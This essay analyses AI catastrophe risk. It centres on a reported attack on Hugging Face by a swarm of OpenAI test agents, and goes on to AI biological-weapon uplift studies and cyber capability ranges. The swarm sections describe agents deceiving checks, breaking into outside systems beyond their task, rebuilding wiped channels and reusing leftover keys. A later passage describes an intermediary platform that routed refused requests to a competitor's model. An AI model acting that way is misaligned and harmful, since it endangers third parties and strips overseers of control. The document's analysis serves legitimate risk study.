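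The barriers performed poorly in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's isolation failed, and its monitoring missed the break-in for days. Hugging Face's detection worked, but only after the agents had gained extensive access. Most of the agents had stopped before the company locked them out, but that can't count as a safeguard until somebody knows why they stopped.

The most credible accident is harder to identify. One approach is to change a single condition and leave everything else as it was.

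| Condition changed | What might have followed | How close this came |
|---|---|---|
| The agents don't stop on July 12 | Another day and a half of the full attack | Close, since nobody knows why they stopped |
| Hugging Face notices nothing | The remaining agents stay longer and copy more data | Fairly close, as other companies have missed similar break-ins |
| The agents delete or alter what they can reach | An outage, or tampered files that reach the company's users | They had some of the necessary access, but they were looking for information |
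| The target is a hospital | Exposed records, and perhaps disrupted care | Less close, because the agents chose Hugging Face for its link to the test |

None of these changes would be enough for a catastrophe by most of the earlier definitions. The last is raised most often. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asks what a similar swarm would do to a bank, hospital or government agency, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) raises the same possibility. It is plausible, since an OpenAI agent had breached Australia's Medicare portal the month before, though that breach also did little damage. For patients to die, agents that breached a hospital would also have to disable something vital, and the hospital would have to lack a workable backup.

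Near-miss reasoning often goes wrong by changing too many conditions at once. Suppose there was a 1-in-10 chance that the agents would pick a hospital, a 1-in-20 chance that they would then disable something vital, and a 1-in-10 chance that the backup would then fail. Each change sounds small, but the chance of all three is 1 in 2,000, so it would be wrong to say that the resulting disaster "nearly happened." The opposite mistake, as with the stages of extinction, is to treat the chances as unrelated and so underestimate the risk. A hospital that is easy to break into may well have poor backups too.

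People can also find a near miss too reassuring. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen damage to its booster seals on several flights, and managers took the safe landings as a sign that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. OpenAI's decision to let the test continue after the June alarm looks like a milder case of the same mistake.

The UK test mentioned earlier was in one respect a nearer miss, because only the maintainer's refusal kept the malicious code out of the project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes the margin in several cases as "narrow" because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It is unclear how much harm would have followed, since other people might have caught the code later.

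### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei draws a larger conclusion from the Hugging Face attack. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment "could have caused catastrophic damage". This is the reasoning behind his warning about the internet. It has four premises:

1. The swarm was seriously misaligned.
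2. Later swarms will be more capable.
3. Later swarms will be about as misaligned.
4. With that much misalignment, greater capability could turn minimal damage into catastrophic damage.

The argument changes only one condition, so it doesn't depend on a series of unlikely events. But "greater" can mean anything from slightly better to vastly better. Even if the attack cost $100 million, which is probably too high, $200 billion would be 2,000 times as much. That change is too large for the attack to count as a near miss, where slightly different conditions would have been enough, so the argument is better read as a forecast.

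The premise that the swarm was misaligned is sound, because misalignment covers unwanted means as well as unwanted ends. The agents also worked hard to deceive what they thought was a check on their behaviour. Amodei calls them a "fanatically devoted collective", which fits the agents that gave up their own chances for the group but fits the vetoed email less well. Their aim was also narrow, since they were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of seeking damage for its own sake.

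Greater capability is the easiest premise to accept. OpenAI's public models have moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 since the attack.

There is less evidence that later swarms will be as misaligned. OpenAI found that the main model cheated and probed off-limits systems more as training went on, because agents sometimes earned rewards that way. Unless developers find and remove such rewards, more training could make the problem worse. Some of the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on July 19 came from a newer model family, so the problem was not confined to one model.

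Anthropic's experience gives some grounds for optimism. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the oldest of the three models involved recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued. A newer one suspected that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise. The newest stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents in three different settings can't establish a trend. It is still unclear whether misalignment will stay at a similar level, and that depends largely on what the companies do.

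A more capable agent might have less reason to misbehave, so damage may not simply rise with capability. In the July test, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had solved. An agent that can solve its task has no need to cheat, and one that had understood the scoring correctly would have submitted its flag and stopped. But even a very capable agent can't complete an impossible task, and developers will keep setting harder tests as models improve. More capable agents that do get stuck could also reach more systems and better hide what they were doing.

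The agents could also cause damage by accident. On July 4, they crashed OpenAI's software service when they were only trying to use it. The same sort of accident in a more important system could do serious damage. This is enough to support Amodei's "could", but it doesn't show how likely catastrophic damage is.

### Was it only a testing failure?

OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding product cut this tendency more than 100-fold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. Together with the small loss, these results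 are a good argument that the attack is weak evidence about the products people buy.

A 100-fold reduction is large, but how many bad runs remain depends on the starting rate and the number of runs. If 1 run in 100 would otherwise go wrong, the reduced rate is 1 in 10,000, which still means 100 bad runs in every million. Agents also influence one another. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. One agent that opens a channel and finds a way in can therefore matter far more than one would expect from an average rate. These conditions are also less unusual inside AI companies, where tests often run without safeguards, than they are for customers.

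"Contained" is also the wrong word for the attack, because another company had to stop it. Hugging Face discovered the attack and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible. That makes it hard to believe the attack was a publicity stunt, a possibility that some commentators raised about such incidents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Similar incidents happened elsewhere, which is the main answer to the argument that the attack was an outlier. Anthropic found three incidents across 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. Two of the three affected organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour, before the site's security tools removed it. AISI found unsanctioned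 actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those ten seem to have involved Claude Mythos 5, or about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. Anthropic's and AISI's rates aren't comparable, because AISI ran a single hard challenge and deliberately gave its agents internet access.

Anthropic regards its own cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, so the models had some reason to think that the companies they attacked were part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents had no such reason. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reasonably cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that they "do not establish an industry pattern". With AISI's report and Meta's disclosure in August, there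 is now something of a pattern, but mainly in hacking tests with reduced safeguards.

### A mess, with one bad sign

The attack fell far short of the numerical thresholds for a catastrophe, and it also mostly looks like a mess on the five tests described earlier.

Outsiders could help Hugging Face, because nearly everyone else's computers were working. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. People could also undo most of the damage, though they can't make copied data secret again.

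Each agent had a limited budget for its task, so the harm would probably have stopped by itself eventually. This is only modestly reassuring, because some budgets lasted for days and OpenAI could start new runs at any time.

The evidence on spread is mixed. The number of agents taking part grew quickly from one to about 1,200, and the attack reached outside companies. Schneier asks how it differs from the Morris worm, a student's experiment that escaped in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. One difference is that the worm copied itself onto each machine it infected. OpenAI's agents controlled other companies' computers remotely, but the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could have switched them off at any point if it had known what they were doing.

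The cause of the attack could clearly strike again, which is one test of how serious a harm is. OpenAI had wiped the agents' earlier message board on July 6, but the agents built new ones within two days of restarting. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, and within a week agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems with keys left over from the earlier activity. Hugging Face could repair its servers, but only OpenAI could deal with the cause. OpenAI shut down the last known version of that model family on July 29, sixteen days after Hugging Face had ended the attack.

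## Could current models help someone kill on a mass scale with a biological or chemical weapon?

OpenAI could have ended the attack on Hugging Face at any point by switching off its own computers. No one could stop a contagious disease so easily, because everyone who catches it can pass it on. This is the main reason discussions of mass death from AI tend to be about biology. One small release could in principle grow into a pandemic, whereas a poisonous chemical doesn't multiply and usually disperses close to the site of its release.

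A local disaster can still be terrible. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. That death toll counts as severe harm by OpenAI's definition, but the leak involved tons of gas and the deaths were all in one area. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with no help from AI, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. If more than 50 of the injuries were serious, the casualties were above California's threshold.

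Most biological attacks would stay local too. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a 1984 attack in which members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. People who fear millions of deaths are worried about a much smaller class of agents, those that spread easily between people, often kill, and that few people are immune to.

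### From intent to harm

An attacker has to choose a biological or chemical agent, get the materials and equipment, make the agent, check that it works, and release it effectively, all without being caught. A text model can help most with reading and planning. It can summarize research, suggest a method, or explain why an experiment failed. It can't supply materials or manual skill, though a model connected to the internet could do some of the paperwork. Most of the steps are physical work, so the question is how much an attacker's chance of completing all of them improves with better advice.

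### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence about beginners is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety filters.

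The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters to models multiplying them by about 2.6.

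The interval is this wide because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

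Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main one.

The participants' experience helps explain the small benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells or a clean technique look like. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and beginners were ill-equipped to notice the errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

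A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways, because the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of linking them into one project. In other ways it could be easier, since a real attacker could get help from other people and work for longer than eight weeks. The trial also included no trained biologists, and the models it tested are well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate of what the best models could do.

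### What newer models can do

Late-2026 models do very well on written tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. Experts average about 22%. The model also passed Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on two long tasks that involve planning how to acquire a dangerous virus. On a test of designing RNA sequences, it matched the best of 57 people recruited from the top of the American job market in biology and machine learning.

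These scores are less alarming than they look, because models already beat experts on such tests when the novices in Hong's study gained so little from AI help. Anthropic also has doubts about some of its own tests. In one, a model must design DNA that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten viruses, but Anthropic plans to retire the test because a passing design might not work in a living cell.

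Exercises with people are more informative. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. None of Anthropic's experts has yet given any model a 4.

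Another exercise paired biologists with doctorates with people skilled at using language models, and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

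Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did somewhat better in similar exercises. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the graders' estimate that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures are also estimates by graders and participants, while Hong's trial had a comparison group that worked without models.

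The evidence suggests that current models help trained people more than beginners. The model's mistakes in Anthropic's exercises included quantities wrong by a factor of ten and doses that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. The people who gain most are therefore those who already had the best chance of succeeding alone, and Hong's trial did not study them.

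### How the companies rate their models

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a known kind of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the rare experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind of weapon.

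Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether a model has passed the lower threshold, so it cautiously assumes that this one has. The company also judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold.

OpenAI has been similarly cautious. It first rated a model High, its second tier for biology and chemistry, in July 2025, and gave GPT-5 the same rating that August. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that either model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for the company's first level of help with such weapons, and in November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level itself. These ratings are about a year old or more,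 and both companies' models have improved greatly since then.

To decide whether a model has reached the higher threshold, Anthropic weighs automated test results against what people found when they worked with the model. It treats high scores as a necessary but insufficient sign of danger. Mythos 5.1 passed the marks Anthropic had set for notable ability on both automated tests. Anthropic still judged it to be below the threshold because people found that it rarely had new ideas, presented overoptimistic plans, sometimes misreported what earlier studies had found, and ignored practical limits such as a small laboratory.

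*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that the judgement rests mostly on these human exercises. Relying on them is defensible because they are closer to real use than a quiz is, but they involve few people and a lot of discretion. A company that wants to release its model may also find it easy to treat the model's remaining weaknesses as decisive.

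Anthropic has changed the higher threshold. An earlier version covered helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies. The new version requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold". In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and conceded that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the older wording, that sounds close to admitting the model had crossed the threshold.

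Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short, but asks what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. He expects someone will one day find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

Simple arithmetic shows why he could be right. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. With help from a model, a team has a 90% chance of completing each of nine steps but only a 1% chance of completing the tenth. Its chance of completing the whole project is 0.9⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.4%. If a new model raises the tenth step to 90%, the team's average chance of success per step rises by only 9 percentage points, from 81% to 90%. But its chance of completing the project rises to about 35%, roughly 90 times as high. A jump like that could go unnoticed if test scores were improving only modestly from one model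 to the next.

The missing step might also come from outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents combined with specialized biological software may have abilities that don't show up when testers examine either alone. AI companies set up the Forum, which also helped fund Hong's trial.

One proposed remedy is to set warning levels between the two thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies should commit in advance to which results would trigger extra precautions, leaving less room for motivated reasoning later. Anthropic already does something like this informally. It gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 stronger biological safeguards than some weaker models, even though it judged that neither had crossed the higher threshold. Fixed levels would make such decisions easier for outsiders to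 check, but they wouldn't help much if capabilities jumped all at once.

### What safeguards change

All of these ratings describe what a model can do with its protections reduced or removed, but most customers use models with the protections in place. Anthropic's filters check biology requests, and when a request triggers a filter on Fable, the system switches to a less capable model. The company also vets the users of Mythos and rewards people who report ways around the filters. With these and other measures in place, Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk from known kinds of weapon low but not negligible.

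Filters also block harmless work. Anthropic changed its biology safeguards in August 2026, and in its tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Most of the benefit was for everyday questions about health and education. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology, stayed off limits. A vaccine researcher could reasonably resent that, but the filter can't detect what the researcher plans to do with the answer.

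Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, provides some evidence of how people try to get around such limits. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In May, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work, at a military research institute, was to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. The request came through a platform that let dozens of life scientists use Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

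In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, though the filters limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Claude Opus 5, however, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how viruses in the smallpox family evade immunity. The other two cases involved toxins and venoms. None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model.

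Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists meant harm, and Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. The cases are therefore poor evidence that anyone is building a weapon with AI, but better evidence that trained virologists want these models for sensitive work and that a determined intermediary can get around one company's limits. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse, and returned within days after Anthropic banned the accounts.

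One company's filters therefore protect the public only if people can't get comparable help elsewhere. That is much harder to ensure with open-weight models, because users can strip out their refusals. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by some months, so those available in late 2026 are probably at least as capable as the models that Hong's novices used in mid-2025, which also had no filters. The trial is therefore a fair guide to the minimum help a beginner can get from a model that nobody can withdraw. If the gap stays this small, anything that companies now restrict in Mythos will eventually be available without restriction, and the safeguards will have given people time to build other defences.

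### How much the number of capable people matters

Sceptics about this danger think that practical skill and materials are still the main obstacles, and that a model's knowledge can't replace the experience of failing at an experiment many times. Their best evidence is Hong's trial, in which 153 people were given a laboratory, materials and safety training, and only nine completed the core tasks. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work, yet its attempted biological attacks killed nobody.

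The opposing view is that a small rise in the number of capable people could be enough. Dario Amodei, as quoted in *How to solve AI biosecurity*, warns that AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" with the technical ability to carry out a large biological attack. Most people who could make a dangerous virus today have spent years in education and employment, so they have a lot to lose and colleagues who might notice if something was wrong. People who acquired the ability quickly because they wanted a weapon would be less likely to have either restraint.

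Suppose that 10,000 specialists could attempt such an attack, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. That is an average of 0.01 attempts a year, or one a century. If AI gives the ability to another 1,000 people, each with a one-in-10,000 chance, it adds 0.1 attempts a year. A 10% increase in the number of capable people would then make attempts 11 times as frequent.

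The sceptics can reply that newcomers are much less likely to succeed. If specialists succeed in 10% of attempts and newcomers in 1%, each group would carry out 0.001 successful attacks a year, so the total would double instead of rising elevenfold. That is still a serious increase if one successful attack could kill millions.

A simple product brings the whole disagreement together:

expected deaths a year = attempts a year × chance of success × deaths per success

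The inputs below are invented, except for two rows that use the central estimate and upper limit from Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis. Applying those figures to a real weapon is speculative, but it shows how much they would matter.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local chemical attack | 2 | 1 in 10 | 50 | 10 |
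| Contagious disease | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Same, with success 1.42 times as likely | 1 | 1.42 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,420 |
| Same, with success 2.62 times as likely | 1 | 2.62 in 10,000 | 10 million | 2,620 |
| Same, with ten times the attempts | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Same, but a model removes the hardest obstacle | 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 100,000 |
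| Contagious disease that health services contain early | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

The number of deaths per success makes the biggest difference. Because of it, a contagious disease accounts for most of the total, even though an attacker is a thousand times less likely to succeed with one than with a chemical. It also makes the average misleading, since in the second row almost every year has no deaths and one year in 10,000 has 10 million.

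The chance of success is almost as important and much harder to estimate. No biological attack in the past 50 years has killed millions of people. By the method used earlier for AI's clean record, that shows only that the yearly rate of such attacks is probably below 3/50, or 6%. The rate in the second row is 600 times lower. Nobody can run a realistic trial to narrow the range.

Even the upper limit of the benefit measured in Hong's trial changes the result by less than a factor of three, while each of the other inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If current models help attackers only as much as mid-2025 models helped novices, they make a rare disaster somewhat more likely. They would matter far more if they removed an obstacle that now stops nearly everyone, or if they greatly increased the number of people who try. Tests so far show little sign that current models remove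 such an obstacle for beginners. It is less clear whether they do so for trained teams, and the tests don't measure whether they lead more people to try.

The last row shows that defences could change the result more than anything else in the table. If early detection, vaccines and protective equipment cut the death toll of a successful attack from 10 million to 10,000, expected deaths would fall a thousandfold, whoever is right about AI. The same defences would also work against natural pandemics.

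## Could current models cause a world-scale cyber disaster?

Cyberattacks happen every day, and people have added up the losses from the worst of them, whereas estimates of deaths from an AI-assisted pandemic rely on guesswork because no such attack has happened.

The most expensive cyberattack on record is probably still NotPetya. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released a program in Ukraine that spread by itself and wiped the computers it reached. Within hours it had disabled companies in many countries, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

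In 2025, a cyberattack shut Jaguar Land Rover's factories for over a month. It cost the British economy about $2.5 billion, making it the country's most damaging cyber event, according to *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025). The higher estimates of the CrowdStrike failure's cost to Britain are similar. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover also harmed more than 5,000 other organizations, many of them suppliers (Computer Weekly, *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*).

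### From billions to trillions

The Jaguar Land Rover figure comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber events from 1 to 5, much as meteorologists grade hurricanes. The grade depends on how many organizations lost at least £1,000 in the UK and on their total losses. The total includes lost business, the cost of responding and any ransom, but not regulators' fines, according to IT Brew (2025). Category 1 starts at £100 million (SCL, *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*). Category 5 is for events that cost more than £5 billion and affect more than 136,000 organizations. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover was in category 3.

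The scale measures money and reach, so it can understate events that cost lives. Computer Weekly reported that the Centre put the CrowdStrike failure in category 3, above a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company that serves London hospitals, even though delays caused by that attack contributed to a patient's death. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a separate six-level scale. Its top level covers attacks that disrupt essential services for a sustained period and lead to severe economic or social consequences or loss of life.

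Amodei's "hundreds of billions of dollars" means at least $200 billion, which is 20 times the loss from NotPetya and far more than any cyberattack has caused. The world produces about $330 billion of goods and services a day, so $200 billion is about what would be lost if a tenth of the world economy stopped for six days.

Insurers have modelled much larger losses. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to study the effects of a hypothetical attack on a major payments system (Lloyd's, 2023). They estimated that the world would lose $2.2 trillion of output over five years in the mildest version and $16 trillion in the most extreme, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion.

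Lloyd's puts the chance of the mildest version at 3.32% over five years and of the most extreme at 0.12%. But it also calls the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event, which would have a 3.3% chance each year. If the figures are yearly, the chance of one of the three modelled versions within five years is about 18%, not 4%. These probabilities are judgments, since nothing like this has happened. Lloyd's also sells over a fifth of the world's cyber insurance, so it benefits when companies worry about such attacks.

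| Event or line | Loss | Compared with NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.5 billion | A quarter |
| CrowdStrike failure, 2024, large American companies only | $5.4 billion | About half |
| Start of category 5, British losses only | About $6.7 billion | Two-thirds |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | 1 |
| CyberCube's once-in-200-years scenarios, insured losses only | Up to about $35 billion | 3.5 times |
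| Amodei's forecast; OpenAI's "severe harm" | At least $200 billion | 20 times |
| Lloyd's mildest scenario | $2.2 trillion | 220 times |
| Bostrom and Ćirković's global catastrophe | $10 trillion | 1,000 times |
| Lloyd's most extreme scenario | $16 trillion | 1,600 times |

CyberCube's figure is much lower than Lloyd's partly because most losses from a cyberattack are uninsured. The table also shows that modellers thought losses far above Amodei's figure were possible before anyone had capable AI agents, so the question is how much more likely AI makes them.

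### What current models can do

The newest government evidence is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent has to take over without human help. The network represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers of AISI's earlier ranges left a weak route for models to find, but they left none in Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC reviewed its design.

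GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

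| Test | What the agent faces | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | A small, weakly defended company network with a planted route | Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026 |
| Cooling Tower (AISI) | A simulated industrial control system | Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular, a security company) | Complete attacks from start to finish | Claude Mythos 5 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 0% |
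| Zero Energy (AISI) | A better-defended company network with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The figures for Cooling Tower and CyScenarioBench come from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence up to June. They are already old, so Gemini 3 Pro's 0%, for instance, is very weak evidence of what Gemini 4 can do.

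AISI was also struck that the Astra models treated the network as a research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test's limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the product that customers use. It also gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no login details, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who had already got inside.

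Zero Energy had automated security controls, but its biggest omission was that nobody was watching for intruders and responding to them. The test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. A median of 15 hours would give a good security team time to notice something. But Hugging Face had real defenders, and the agents still gained extensive access there in under 13 hours. The Zero Energy range was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, so a model had less to search but also fewer ways in.

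AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of technical skill, since more time or better tools might improve the scores. But an attack on a live company might be less successful, because the test didn't include defenders.

### How the companies rate them

OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical", its top tier for cyberattack capabilities. AISI thinks its own results support the rating, because the models devised a new attack on a hardened target from a single high-level goal.

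This rating is stronger evidence than a test score because OpenAI's tiers are supposed to track its high threshold for severe harm. So by its own method, OpenAI already sells models that could contribute to harm on that scale if nobody restrained them. The rating doesn't measure how likely the harm is. OpenAI released the models with tighter cyber safeguards, and only approved security users can get a version that refuses fewer requests.

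Restrictions like these, or Anthropic's on Mythos 5.2, don't work on open-weight models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than earlier ones. Neither model finished the institute's hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so anyone could download a model with comparable cyber abilities about five months later. That fits AISI's July estimate that open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

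### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm could become able to take over the internet. The warning concerned a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that its controllers can keep hold of while defenders try to take it back. He also worried that the possible damage would keep growing as models improved.

He based this partly on the attack on Hugging Face and partly on the pace of progress. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

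Evidence on cyber abilities fits his view of the pace fairly well. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded even that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, tasks would become about 2.4 times as long in six months and 5.9 times as long in twelve. The Zero Energy result, published after the essay, also fits his view. None of this shows that any particular ability, such as keeping control of millions of computers, will arrive by a given date.

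Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei within hours that the companies needed to "pace the frontier", as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. Altman endorsed the policy but didn't mention the botnet in his post.

Numa Dhamani's objection, the most technical in Sabin's article, is that the internet is diverse. A flaw in one company's router doesn't help an attacker break into another company's phone, so an attacker would need many separate flaws and would have to keep finding new ones as engineers fixed the old ones. This is a strong reason to doubt the literal claim, and no botnet has ever held more than a small share of the world's connected devices.

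But Amodei's damage figure doesn't depend on the literal claim. CrowdStrike's update reached less than 1% of Windows machines and still cost billions. In 2016, attackers used Mirai, a botnet of about 600,000 devices at its peak, to overwhelm one company that directs internet traffic, disrupting Twitter, Netflix and many other sites for much of a day. Rahul Madduluri argues that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. NotPetya, which spread from one country's accounting software, is the best evidence for his view.

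Franzen cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a widely used repository of software packages, in May. Researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages. No global damage followed, so the case is stronger evidence that agents will attack such a supplier than that they can do much harm through one.

Dhamani found Amodei's phrase "take over" vague. It could mean that a swarm controls most connected devices, that it can switch off important services at any time, or that defenders can't remove it. The last meaning is closest to Amodei's word "persistent", and it would make the event very different from the CrowdStrike failure.

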